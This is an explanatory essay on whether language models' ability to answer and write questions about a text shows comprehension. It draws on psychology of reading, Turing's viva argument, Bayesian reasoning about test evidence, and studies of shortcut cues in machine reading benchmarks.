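# Does a model's ability to ask and answer questions about a text show that it understands the text?

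## What reading tests ask for and what comprehension is

In a reading comprehension test, someone reads a text and answers questions about it. Schools use these tests to find out whether pupils have understood what they read, and teachers often take a good question from a pupil as a sign of understanding too. Researchers now give both tasks to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply. These models answer most ordinary reading questions correctly and will write questions about any text on request. Few people would doubt that a child who did the same had understood the text, but the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

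Part of the trouble is that "reading test" covers several different tasks, and "understanding" several different achievements.

### Kinds of test item

Take this short passage:

> Marta left a bowl of dough on the shelf above the stove and went out to feed the hens. While she was out, her brother lit the stove to dry his boots. When she came back, the dough had run over the side of the bowl, and she spent ten minutes scraping it off the leather.

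A test item is one question about a passage, along with any answer options. Even a three-sentence passage can have items that require quite different things of the reader.

| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out a phrase | Where did Marta leave the dough? | "on the shelf above the stove" |
| Choose among options | Why did the dough run over? (a) The bowl had a crack. (b) The warmth made it rise. (c) A hen knocked it. | (b) |
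| Answer freely | How did dough get onto the leather? | The boots were drying under the shelf and it dripped on them, or words to that effect |
| Say that the passage does not answer | What did Marta's brother put on the shelf? | The passage does not say |
| Write a question | Ask something that would show whether a reader has followed the story. | Many, some much better than others |

*QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of question-answering tests for machines, compares most of these formats. Answers copied from the text are easy to mark because they must appear in it, but this prevents the examiner from asking about anything the text leaves unsaid, such as why the dough rose. Multiple-choice questions remove that limit and let the examiner choose which mistakes to include as options. However, good wrong options are hard to write, and anyone who has baked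 bread might pick (b) without having seen the passage. Free answers come closest to how people question one another, but they are the hardest to mark because most questions have many acceptable answers.

Questions that the passage does not answer test whether a reader notices that the answer is missing. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced a large set of them in SQuAD 2.0, a test built on Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote these questions using answerable ones as examples, so that the two kinds would look alike. The example about the brother works the same way. The passage mentions a brother, a shelf and something that someone put on it, so a careless reader will reply "a bowl of dough".

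In question generation, the reader writes the questions, and how much this shows about comprehension depends heavily on the question. A pupil can produce "Who lit the stove?" by replacing the subject of a sentence with "who". "Would the boots have stayed clean if he had dried them in the yard?" is hard to think of without having worked out where the boots were. Rogers and her co-authors also separate probing questions, whose writer already knows the answer, from questions asked to find something out. A pupil who wants to know how long dough takes to rise is asking the second kind, and has noticed something the passage leaves open.

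### Three levels of comprehension

Much of the research on how readers understand a text like the Marta passage builds on a theory by the psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk. The theory distinguishes three things a reader may take from a text: its wording, the network of propositions it states, and a model of the situation it describes.

Psychologists call the network of propositions the textbase. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) gives a fairly exact account of how a reader builds it. A proposition has a predicate and one or more arguments, as in (LIGHT, BROTHER, STOVE) for what the brother did and (ABOVE, SHELF, STOVE) for where the shelf is. Two propositions connect if they share an argument, as these two share the stove. Because working memory is small, the reader takes in a few propositions at a time and checks whether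 any of them shares an argument with the few still held in memory. If none does, the reader searches the earlier text, and if that fails too, adds a connecting proposition from general knowledge. Further rules drop detail and merge what is left into the gist, here something like "rising dough made a mess of the boots".

A text can pass this check even when the reader gets very little from it. The last sentence about Marta passes because it shares Marta and the dough with the earlier sentences, so a reader could accept it without realising that the leather is the boots. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) repeats a more extreme example from earlier work. Two fishmongers in a Danish town fight. One has a cousin in prison and is twice the cousin's age. He has a wife, who has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence links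 to the one before, but together they don't describe any particular situation.

The fishmonger text fails to produce a situation model, which is a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, as distinct from its wording. Van Dijk and Kintsch introduced the term in 1983 and defined it, as quoted by the psychologist Gernsbacher, as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation". Building one takes knowledge from outside the text. To picture what happened in Marta's kitchen, a reader has to know that dough rises, and that it rises faster in a warm place.

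One question for each level shows how they come apart:

- Wording: did the dough run over the *side* of the bowl or over its *edge*?
- Textbase: what did Marta scrape off the leather?
- Situation model: where were the boots when the dough ran over?

Someone who has never seen bread made can work out that "it" refers to the dough, and so answer "dough" to the textbase question, but have no idea how the dough left the bowl or where the boots must have stood. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe such a reader of a text on the heart, who could recite two sentences about the valves and report that they were about valves, but could draw no correct inferences about how a heart works. They do not count this as really understanding the text. Conversely, a reader who pictures the whole kitchen clearly may not remember whether the text used "side" or "edge", since, as Graesser and Zwaan note,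 people mostly remember the exact wording of only the latest clause.

A right answer may not even show that the reader has the textbase. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) applies the three levels to tests for machines, using a story about a princess who escapes from a tower and ends up in a forest. A reader asked where she wandered might simply look for a place in the text. People take similar shortcuts. In *Reading comprehension questions can uncover textbase holes*, Matuschak (2023) recounts asking a language model for questions on part of a linear algebra textbook that he had just read with some care. He found that several of the questions concerned sections he had not taken in at all. He then leafed back through the chapter for sentences whose terms matched those in the question.

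The evidence that ordinary readers build situation models comes largely from their mistakes. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a 1972 experiment in which people heard that three turtles rested on a log while a fish swam beneath *them*. Later they often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. When the turtles rested *beside* the log, people rarely made this mistake. The wording changes in the same way in both cases, but the two versions describe the same scene only when the turtles are on the log.

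Fletcher and Chrysler (1990) separated all three levels with a single design, which Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007) describe in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*. Subjects read about a rich man's art treasures, including, in rising order of price, a Persian carpet (also called a rug), a painting, a necklace and a vase. One sentence said that the necklace cost more than the *carpet*, and subjects later had to pick its last word from two options. When the alternative was *rug*, only memory for wording could help. When it was *painting*, memory for propositions could help too, although the sentence would still be true with the wrong word. When it was *vase*, the wrong word made the sentence false in the story, so memory for the situation could also help. Subjects beat chance on the first choice, did better on the second and did best on the third, so each level added something.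 This is good evidence that readers hold all three kinds of information. It doesn't settle whether they store them separately, and Kintsch and Rawson don't claim that they do.

A situation model has recognisable contents, so an examiner can test for it. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) drew on the psychology of reading for four groups of questions that anyone who has understood a story should be able to answer: where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why people act as they do. In Marta's kitchen, the boots are under the shelf, the fire was lit while she was out, the warmth raised the dough, and the brother wanted dry feet. The researchers objected that the writers of existing tests looked for difficult questions without first deciding what a reader should have grasped, and so hardly ever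 asked about things that seem obvious to people.

### How a language model answers

A language model receives the passage and the question as a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually among the most probable, and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models generate reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for every later token. The model uses this same procedure for all the item formats above, whether the answer is the letter (b), a copied phrase or the words "the passage does not say".

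Without a search engine or another tool, a model can draw its answers only from the input and from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while it answers. Because the story is new, the model can only get the fact that Marta's brother lit the stove from the input, but it has to get the fact that warmth makes dough rise from its weights. When a passage is about a well-known subject, the two sources overlap. If the text gives Einstein's year of birth and the model answers "1879", we can't tell from the answer alone which source it came from.

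### Performance, comprehension and consciousness

People who ask whether a model understands a text may be asking whether it answers questions about it correctly, whether it does so by representing what the text says, as a reader with a situation model does, or whether it is conscious of anything while it answers.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human, experiential understanding. It also holds that models have no phenomenal consciousness, but someone who disagrees with that can still accept the distinction. A reading test could not settle whether models are conscious, because the theory of situation models does not require that having a situation model feel like anything.

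What reading tests might settle is comprehension, and there the difficulty is how far performance counts as evidence for it. On some definitions the two are the same. Sugawara and her colleagues cite one from 2013, by Burges, on which a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer, to the satisfaction of native speakers, any question about it that most of them could answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the word "understanding" has no agreed definition, and that there are also model-based accounts, on which a machine may lack understanding if it has no satisfactory internal representations. The theory of situation models is an account of this second type. Applied to a language model, it asks whether something inside the model stands for the boots under the shelf, changes when the story changes, and feeds into every answer that depends on where the boots are.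 (Some critics doubt that a system trained only on text can represent meanings in the first place.)

In practice, a model can answer questions about a text correctly without understanding it. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, asked four models from 2024 to answer questions and name the sentences that supported each answer. The models gave a right answer with the wrong support in 2 to 5 percent of cases where one sentence was enough, and in 13 to 23 percent of cases where the answer depended on several. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models were taking shortcuts. That may well be so, but the lists of supporting sentences were also generated by the models, and a model could use the right sentences and report them badly. The study's main accuracy measure also required an exact match, and if the same rule applied here, listing one extra sentence would have made the support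 wrong.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested instead whether a model's answers about one scene fit together. In their passages, one person puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with or without the first person seeing. The researchers cut the passages off after words such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. They counted an answer as correct if the right place was more probable. The best model, Olmo 2 with 13 billion weights, was better at identifying where the object was than at predicting where someone with a false belief would look for it. But the probabilities it gave for where the person who moved the object would look also depended on whether the first person had seen the move, which should make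 no difference. Olmo 2 is small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models. It does show that a model can get many single questions right even when its answers don't together describe one consistent scene.

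## The argument from questions and answers to understanding

The best-known argument for treating good answers as evidence of understanding predates language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A year earlier, Professor Jefferson had objected that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of the game with a single candidate, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

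Turing's imagined candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests a spring day instead, and the candidate objects that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to Christmas. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

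The examiner bases each question on the last answer, so a candidate can't prepare the replies. A machine that only played back a recording of a sonnet would fail by the second question. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine as "an easy contrivance" if it kept answering well. He also argued that if we had to feel a machine's thoughts to know that it thinks, we would have to doubt that other people think too. This point is weaker than the rest of his argument, because we have other reasons to believe that people think, such as their having brains like ours.

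Wendy Lehnert applied the argument to reading. Her *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977), which describes a program that reads stories and answers questions about them, calls the ability to answer questions about a text "the strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension". This is because an examiner can ask about any aspect of a story, such as who did what, why they did it, or what would have happened otherwise. An examiner who suspects a gap in a reader's understanding can ask about it directly, even if the reader would have left that point out of a summary. In *The Process of Question Answering* (1978), Lehnert held that a theory of how people answer questions must include a theory of how they organise and search their memory. On this view, an answer is informative because of what the reader must have stored to give it. For example, a reader who can say why Marta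 had to clean the boots has connected the stove, the dough and the place where the boots were drying.

Burges (2013), in *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, turned the idea into the definition that Sugawara et al. cite, which requires a machine to answer any question about a passage that most native speakers could answer. He also required that the answers contain nothing irrelevant, which stops a machine from passing by repeating the whole passage every time. He did not want to keep Turing's game as the goal because it rewards fooling people, and users might be happy with a machine they could recognise because it was cleverer than any human.

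The definition is demanding mainly because it covers "any question", and no real test can include every question. Burges and his colleagues had released a test with 660 stories at the level of a typical seven-year-old and four multiple-choice questions on each. Random guessing would score 25 percent. A simple word-matching program scored about 60 percent, even though it falls far short of the definition and nobody would say it understands the stories.

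### What a good question shows

Writing a question seems to take more than answering one, because the writer has to decide what is worth asking. Microsoft Research's *Advancing machine comprehension with question generation* argues that asking good questions takes skills beyond those needed to answer them, and that a system can often copy an answer out of the text, whereas a question may need words that appear nowhere in it. Suppose a reader of the story about Marta asks, "Did her brother know that the dough was up there?" The answer isn't in the passage, and it determines whether he was careless or unlucky. To think of the question, the reader has to see both what matters in the story and what is missing from it.

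*Are Large Language Models Fit For Guided Reading?* (2023) applies the argument to language models, treating the ability to generate meaningful questions and answers as one indicator that a model comprehends a text. It distinguishes questions that require inference from those that do not. To score the models' questions, the study joined them into one string and measured its similarity to a string of reference questions. A model can do well on that measure by imitating the usual wording of such questions, without understanding why anyone would ask them.

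The ELOQUENT lab's *Topical PISA Quiz Task*, from 2026, sets a harder standard. Models write items for a given text, in the style of the PISA reading tests that the OECD runs for 15-year-olds, and people who develop the real tests score the results. The items should cover the whole text and vary in difficulty, and they should call on different abilities, from finding a fact to noticing that two sources conflict. It is hard to see how a writer could meet all of these criteria on an unfamiliar text without some grasp of how its parts fit together. (The same lab's Sensemaking task, in which models write, answer and mark questions, adopts the argument outright.)

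How much a question shows about understanding also depends on how much of the work the asker did. Microsoft Research trained a system to write a question when given a text and an answer, and rewarded it partly for how well a question-answering system then performed. The question-writing system never had to choose what to ask about, and most of the evidence for the argument comes from that choice.

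Among people, asking questions is linked to understanding, but less directly than teachers might expect. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, noticed that beginners at a programming seminar asked almost nothing while the experts dominated the discussion. They then recruited 60 students who knew nothing about computers and trained half of them for 25 to 50 minutes on a simple text editor. All 60 then learnt a different editor from either an easy or a hard manual, printed on 30 cards. The students said every thought and question aloud, and the experimenter never replied. The table gives the average number of concepts each group asked about.

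| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Trained students | 5.9 | 15.3 |

The untrained students asked far more questions than the trained students when using the easy manual, but slightly fewer when using the hard one. The difference with the hard manual is small relative to the standard deviation within each group, 7.6, and is statistically significant only after adjusting for how many questions each student had asked earlier about the rules of an unfamiliar board game. The effect of training reverses with the difficulty of the manual whether or not this adjustment is made. Miyake and Norman concluded that knowing too little hinders asking questions as much as knowing too much.

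A pupil who asks nothing may have understood everything or be completely lost, and a teacher can't tell which by counting questions. The content of the questions may be more informative. In a study by van der Meij, reported in *Question asking*, fifth graders had to work out the meanings of words and could ask for help. When they had to produce their own questions, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones.

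All of these people asked questions because they wanted to know something. A language model that writes ten questions on request may not have found any gap in its knowledge, so the results only partly apply to it. The number of questions is even weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a pupil, because the user chooses that number.

Other research has tested whether asking questions helps pupils to learn. *Teaching Students to Generate Questions* (Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman, 1996) reviewed studies in which teachers trained pupils to ask questions about what they read and then tested their comprehension of new texts. The median gain was 0.36 standard deviations on standardised tests, enough to move an average pupil to the 64th percentile, and 0.86 on tests written by the experimenters, enough to move one to the 81st. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because experimenters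 may write tests that suit what they have just taught. *Self-Questioning Strategy for Struggling Readers*, a later review of ten studies of weaker readers and pupils with learning disabilities, found mixed effects.

These gains do not show that a pupil's questions measure comprehension. Underlining may help someone remember a chapter, but teachers don't grade it as evidence of understanding. In an experiment that Edutopia's *The Research Is In* describes, psychology students who wrote questions about a lesson scored 56 percent on a test a week later, against 42 percent for those who studied it again. Students who had taken a short quiz instead also scored 56 percent, so writing questions worked about as well as another form of active practice. The experiment measured learning by the students' test answers, not by the questions they wrote.

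### The inference as a likelihood ratio

How strongly a right answer supports comprehension depends on how often those who do *not* comprehend also get it right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

> odds of comprehension after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of those who comprehend ÷ pass rate of those who do not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we initially put the probability that a model understands a passage at 50 percent, and that 95 percent of systems that understand it would pass the test. If 70 percent of systems that don't understand it would also pass, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, and a pass raises the probability of understanding only to 58 percent. If just 10 percent of those that don't understand it would pass, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to about 90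 percent.

On the first test, a failure would change the probability more than a pass would, lowering it to 14 percent. The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach only 13 percent after a pass on the first test and 51 percent after a pass on the second. So two people can agree about a model's scores and the quality of the test but still disagree about whether the model understands.

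Examiners who test people have some idea of how often pupils who haven't understood the text will pass, and they try to keep that rate low. *Readability Research* (2021) describes comprehension questions as the most common way to assess reading comprehension, and mentions one way to screen them, which is to drop any question that trial readers say they could answer without the passage. That works less well for a language model, which may retain facts from its training that no trial reader knows. The pass rate without understanding is the number in the formula that we can least safely carry over from people to models.

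*Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) shows how researchers can try to make a test harder to pass without understanding. After finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at least matched people on a test of discourse comprehension, the study used three American admissions tests with harder reading sections. It corrected the scores for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It considered the LSAT, the test for law schools, especially suited to detecting true understanding because its questions often require reasoning beyond the literal text. Both measures help, since the correction addresses one way of passing without reading and the harder questions are more difficult to answer by matching words. But the study reported percentiles, which rank GPT-4 against human candidates and don't show how a system with no comprehension would have scored.

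Asking more questions gives stronger evidence of understanding if a system that does not understand the text has a fresh chance of failing each one, but not if a single shortcut answers them all. The table below starts from even odds that a system understands the text and assumes that a system that does gets each question right 95 percent of the time. In the middle column, a system that does not understand the text gets each question right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. In the last column, 70 percent of such systems have a shortcut that answers every question, and the rest fail on the first question.

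| Items answered, all correctly | Probability of comprehension if errors are independent | Probability of comprehension if one shortcut solves every item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 65% | 56% |
| 5 | 82% | 53% |
| 10 | 95% | 46% |

The figures in the last column even fall, because a system that comprehends gets one item in 20 wrong and the shortcut never does. Real shortcuts are less reliable than that, so a perfect score shouldn't count against a model. Still, once the first item has ruled out the systems without the shortcut, the other nine add no evidence of comprehension. For example, a baker who had never seen the passage about Marta could answer ten questions about why warm dough rises. One question about where the boots were would be better evidence of comprehension than the last nine of these.

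### Certifying answers over a whole subject

If the choice of questions matters so much, a definition of understanding should specify it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, start by observing that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. They call this subject matter the scope, and define it as a set of questions together with the probability that each will come up. The scope also includes natural rephrasings of each question, so that a system can't pass by responding to one particular wording.

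Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1. "I don't know" is allowed, but it scores very low when the question asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and high when the question is a problem that nobody has solved. A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham ban ridiculous answers because an average score can hide them. A system that averages 0.9 might answer nine questions perfectly and the tenth with nonsense. They give an example from ChatGPT in November 2023. Given a puzzle about three overlapping events, A, B and C, it wrote that A started first and then gave an order in which A came last. They allow for rare lapses, since people have them too. One way to set the limit is to require a 95 percent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous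 answer, which permits roughly one ridiculous answer in 2,000.

No examiner can ask every question in an interesting scope, so the examiner draws questions at random and calculates how far the results might mislead. The simplest case is a run without any failures. If a system fails a proportion *p* of the questions in the scope, the probability that it gets through *n* independently drawn questions without a failure is

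> (1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that fails on 1 percent of questions has a probability of 0.99^300, or about 0.049, of answering 300 questions without a failure. The probability is even lower for a system that fails more often, so after such a run the examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* questions without a failure is about 3 ÷ *n*.

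By the same formula, lowering the upper limit on the rate of ridiculous answers to about one in 2,000 takes nearly 6,000 questions, all answered without one. If the model gives three ridiculous answers, even 10,000 questions are too few. Estimating the average score takes fewer questions. If a model averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions, the bounds on its true average are about 0.875 and 0.924. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest about 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. If a person is paid ten dollars to assess each answer, the larger test would cost $100,000, and the examiner would have to repeat it whenever the developer retrained the model.

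Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose using explanations to reduce the number of questions an examiner has to ask. If a system shows the procedure by which it multiplies two numbers, the examiner can give it credit for many multiplications that nobody asked about. This assumes that the system really used the procedure and that it would apply it reliably in other cases. They acknowledge that the second assumption is especially optimistic. They also require the procedure to be unambiguous, such as a piece of code, because ChatGPT had defended its wrong answers about the three events with explanations that merely sounded convincing.

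They concluded that language models understood only trivial subjects. They were judging the reliability of models up to 2024, and an examiner can apply the same procedure to any later model.

The procedure certifies performance over the scope from which the examiner drew the questions. For a reading test, the natural scope would be the one in Burges's definition, every question about the passage that most native speakers could answer, but nobody has a list of those to draw from. In practice people write the questions, and 300 questions by writers with similar habits are not a random sample of any wider set. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scope as given, but they also see the danger that Dunietz and colleagues pointed out, that the people writing the questions will leave out those too obvious to occur to them. They aren't sure how serious this is, because a system without common sense should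 eventually fail the harder questions too. That may hold for people, whose harder skills usually rest on easier ones, but it needs checking for a model.

Even if a system answered every question in a complete scope flawlessly, this would establish only how well it answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham infer understanding from good answers by relying on pragmatism, particularly the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's principle that our idea of a thing consists entirely of its conceivable practical effects. If understanding a subject is just answering questions about it well, the only remaining doubt is sampling error, and looking inside the system could add nothing. A drawback of this view is that a giant lookup table with a good answer stored for every question would also understand the subject.

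Anyone who thinks comprehension requires a situation model needs an empirical premise instead, namely that no system could answer so many and such varied questions about a passage without representing the situation it describes. In terms of Bayes' rule, this means that the pass rate of test-takers who do not comprehend the passage falls towards zero as the questions become more varied. The premise could be true of people and false of language models, and researchers can test it by looking for ways to reach the right answers without such a representation.

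## Answers found from cues in the question, the options and matching words

Some of these ways lie in the test itself. A surface cue is a feature of the wording or format that points to the right answer without the reader having to work out the meaning. The question under this passage has several:

> The ferry broke down in October. Ilse Brandt repaired the engine over the winter, using parts from a scrapyard. In April, Tomas Reyl took the first passengers across.
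>
> *Who repaired the engine of the ferry?*

A very simple program can answer it in three steps.

1. The question begins with "who", so the answer is probably a person's name. The passage has two, Ilse Brandt and Tomas Reyl.
2. The other main words in the question are "repaired", "engine" and "ferry". The first sentence of the passage has one of them, the second has two and the third has none, so the program picks the second.
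3. The second sentence has only one name in it, so the program returns "Ilse Brandt".

The program's steps don't require knowledge of what an engine is. They would still give the right answer if Ilse Brandt had *glimmed the fode* over the winter and the question were who glimmed the fode of the ferry.

Now add a sentence to the end of the passage:

> Oskar Lund repaired the engine of the ferry inspector's car.

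This sentence contains all three words, so the program answers "Oskar Lund". A person who has followed the passage will hardly notice the added sentence, because a car and a ferry are different vehicles.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested 16 published systems by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. They used the first version of SQuAD, in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. Their software first changed some of the names, nouns and adjectives in the question, so that a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. It then combined the changed question with a false answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park", to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television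 distribution." Paid online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

Jia and Liang scored the systems by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they added the one of up to five sentences that lowered a system's score most, the average for the 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the comparison is unfair to people because if five groups answer the same question and only the worst result counts, ordinary slips will lower the score even if the added sentences mislead nobody. When the added sentence was chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems lost almost 30.

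*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) examined how common such cues are in 12 tests. One example asks when hackers got into the e-mail system of Sony Pictures. The passage contains a single date, November 2014, and a system that saw only the word "when" returned it. On SQuAD as a whole, the system scored an F1 of 77.2 with complete questions, 44.6 with the first four words of each and 14.9 with the first word alone. Word overlap helped even more, as the answer to 76 percent of the questions was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Only 16 percent of SQuAD's questions remained after those that either cue made easy were excluded, and the system scored 45.2 on them.

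All of these systems are far weaker than current language models, which would have no trouble with the ferry inspector's car. But misleading text can still make a language model less accurate. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) tested a language model on answering questions from documents retrieved by a search, then mixed in misleading ones. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, accuracy fell from 35 percent to 25 percent with adversarial passages and to 23 percent with passages that conflicted with the others. The drop with conflicting passages is weaker evidence of shortcuts, since a careful reader may also go wrong when two documents disagree. The model also got only 35 percent right to begin with, so it is a poor guide to how the best models would perform.

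### Removing the passage, removing the question and scrambling the words

A cruder check is to take away something a reader should need. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the leading systems of the time on tests after replacing either the passages or the questions with random material. In three of the tests, the system had to fill in a missing word. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and removes a word from the next one. The CNN test removes a name from a sentence summarising a news article. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the opening of one article and supplies another article about the same events.

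| Test | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (names) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In Who-did-What, a system that wasn't given the question chose the right person more than half the time, from an average of 3.5 candidates. When the missing word in the Children's Book Test was a verb, another system did slightly better without the story (55.7 percent) than with it (52.5 percent). The CNN test was harder to answer without the question or the text, probably because its makers had replaced all names with codes, which stops a system from using what it has learnt about particular people.

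Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually well designed a year after Jia and Liang had shown how easily systems went wrong on it. Both results can be right. A system needs both the question and the passage to match words between them, so removing either one prevents word matching as well as any real comprehension. A low score without the passage rules out guessing from the question alone, but it doesn't show whether the system understands the passage or only searches it for matching words.

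Scrambling the passage gets closer to that question, because the words are still there to be matched. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, took BERT, a language model from 2018, and ten tests, and damaged the input in a dozen ways. The model kept on average

- 95.4 percent of its score when the sentences of the passage were in random order
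- 89.2 percent when the passage had lost its function words, such as "the", "of" and "not"
- 78.5 percent when the words within each sentence were in random order.

In a test much like the glimmed fode example, they also replaced every word in SQuAD's passages and questions with a code that gave only its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin" might become "noun7" wherever it appeared in that passage. A reader couldn't tell what such a passage describes, but BERT, after training on text in this form, still reached an F1 of 61.2, compared with 91.5 on the original.

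The results for scrambled words are harder to interpret. "Boots dry stove brother lit his to the" is bad English, but most people can tell what happened. Sugawara and colleagues examined 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had originally answered correctly, and judged that a person could still find good grounds for answering 70 percent of them with the words of each sentence shuffled, about the same as BERT's score. Answering those questions doesn't require grammar, but a model that answers them may still have got the meaning from the words. The results for RACE, a collection of multiple-choice English exams for schools, are more suspicious. With the words of the whole passage shuffled together, people could have answered 30 percent of the 20 sampled questions, while BERT answered 75 percent. The researchers suspected that the model was using cues in the options that people don't notice.

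### Answering from the options alone

Someone who saw only the three options for why Marta's dough ran over might well guess the question and then the answer. A reader can also guess an answer from the options with less reasoning, for example if one is much longer than the rest or is the odd one out.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four openly available language models the options, without the questions, from three multiple-choice tests of school science, academic subjects and common sense. The tests did not depend on long passages. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly beat the score from always choosing the most common answer letter, once by 33 percentage points.

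The researchers then looked for the reason. If the models had memorised the tests, they should have been able to name the correct letter when given the question with four blank options, but they mostly couldn't. The models were probably comparing the options rather than only picking ones that look right by themselves, because on two of the tests they did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four.

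Finally, the researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. The models did about as well this way as when they chose an option directly. The researchers examined 43 cases from the science test in which Llama 2 chose the right option and invented a question that the options could answer. In 42 percent of these, the invented question meant the same as the real one. When the model chose a wrong option, its question never matched the real one.

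It seems harsh to call it cheating when a model answers from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that. The paper's software for checking tests counts an item as flawed only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer is not the real one.

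Newer models seem to infer the question from the options more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options and read samples of the reasoning that three of them produced. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7 percent of the science questions right. On that test, when a model's reasoning included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real one in 83 percent of successful cases and 9 percent of failures. Some of the reasoning was much weaker, as when one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". The stated reasoning may not be what produced the answers, although it passed the usual checks for this. The researchers also could not rule out that the questions were in the models' training data.

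Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. A pupil who can reconstruct a science question from its options and then answer it knows some science, which is what a science test is meant to measure. A reading test is meant to measure whether the pupil has understood a particular passage, and reasoning from the options, however clever, is no evidence of that.

Even when a model can see the passage, options make a question easier because the model can rule out the bad ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by combining the options for several questions about the same passage into one list and asking models to match each question to its answer. This makes elimination harder because the list also includes the answers to other questions about the passage. On QuALITY, a test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest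 model, fell only from 95.5 to 92.3 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, fell from 70.4 to 46.7 percent. The length of the list doesn't explain these drops, since no model did worse than on the ordinary test when the researchers filled the list with answers to questions about other passages. Elimination therefore contributed little to Gemini's score but a great deal to Qwen's.

Another remedy is to hide the options at first. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 tests and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models perform without options, as long as the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options.

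### People answer without the passage too

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave college students reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did well also tended to have high scores on the verbal part of the real SAT, and the questions that were hard with the passages were mostly hard without them. The researchers concluded that the task substantially measured things other than reading comprehension.

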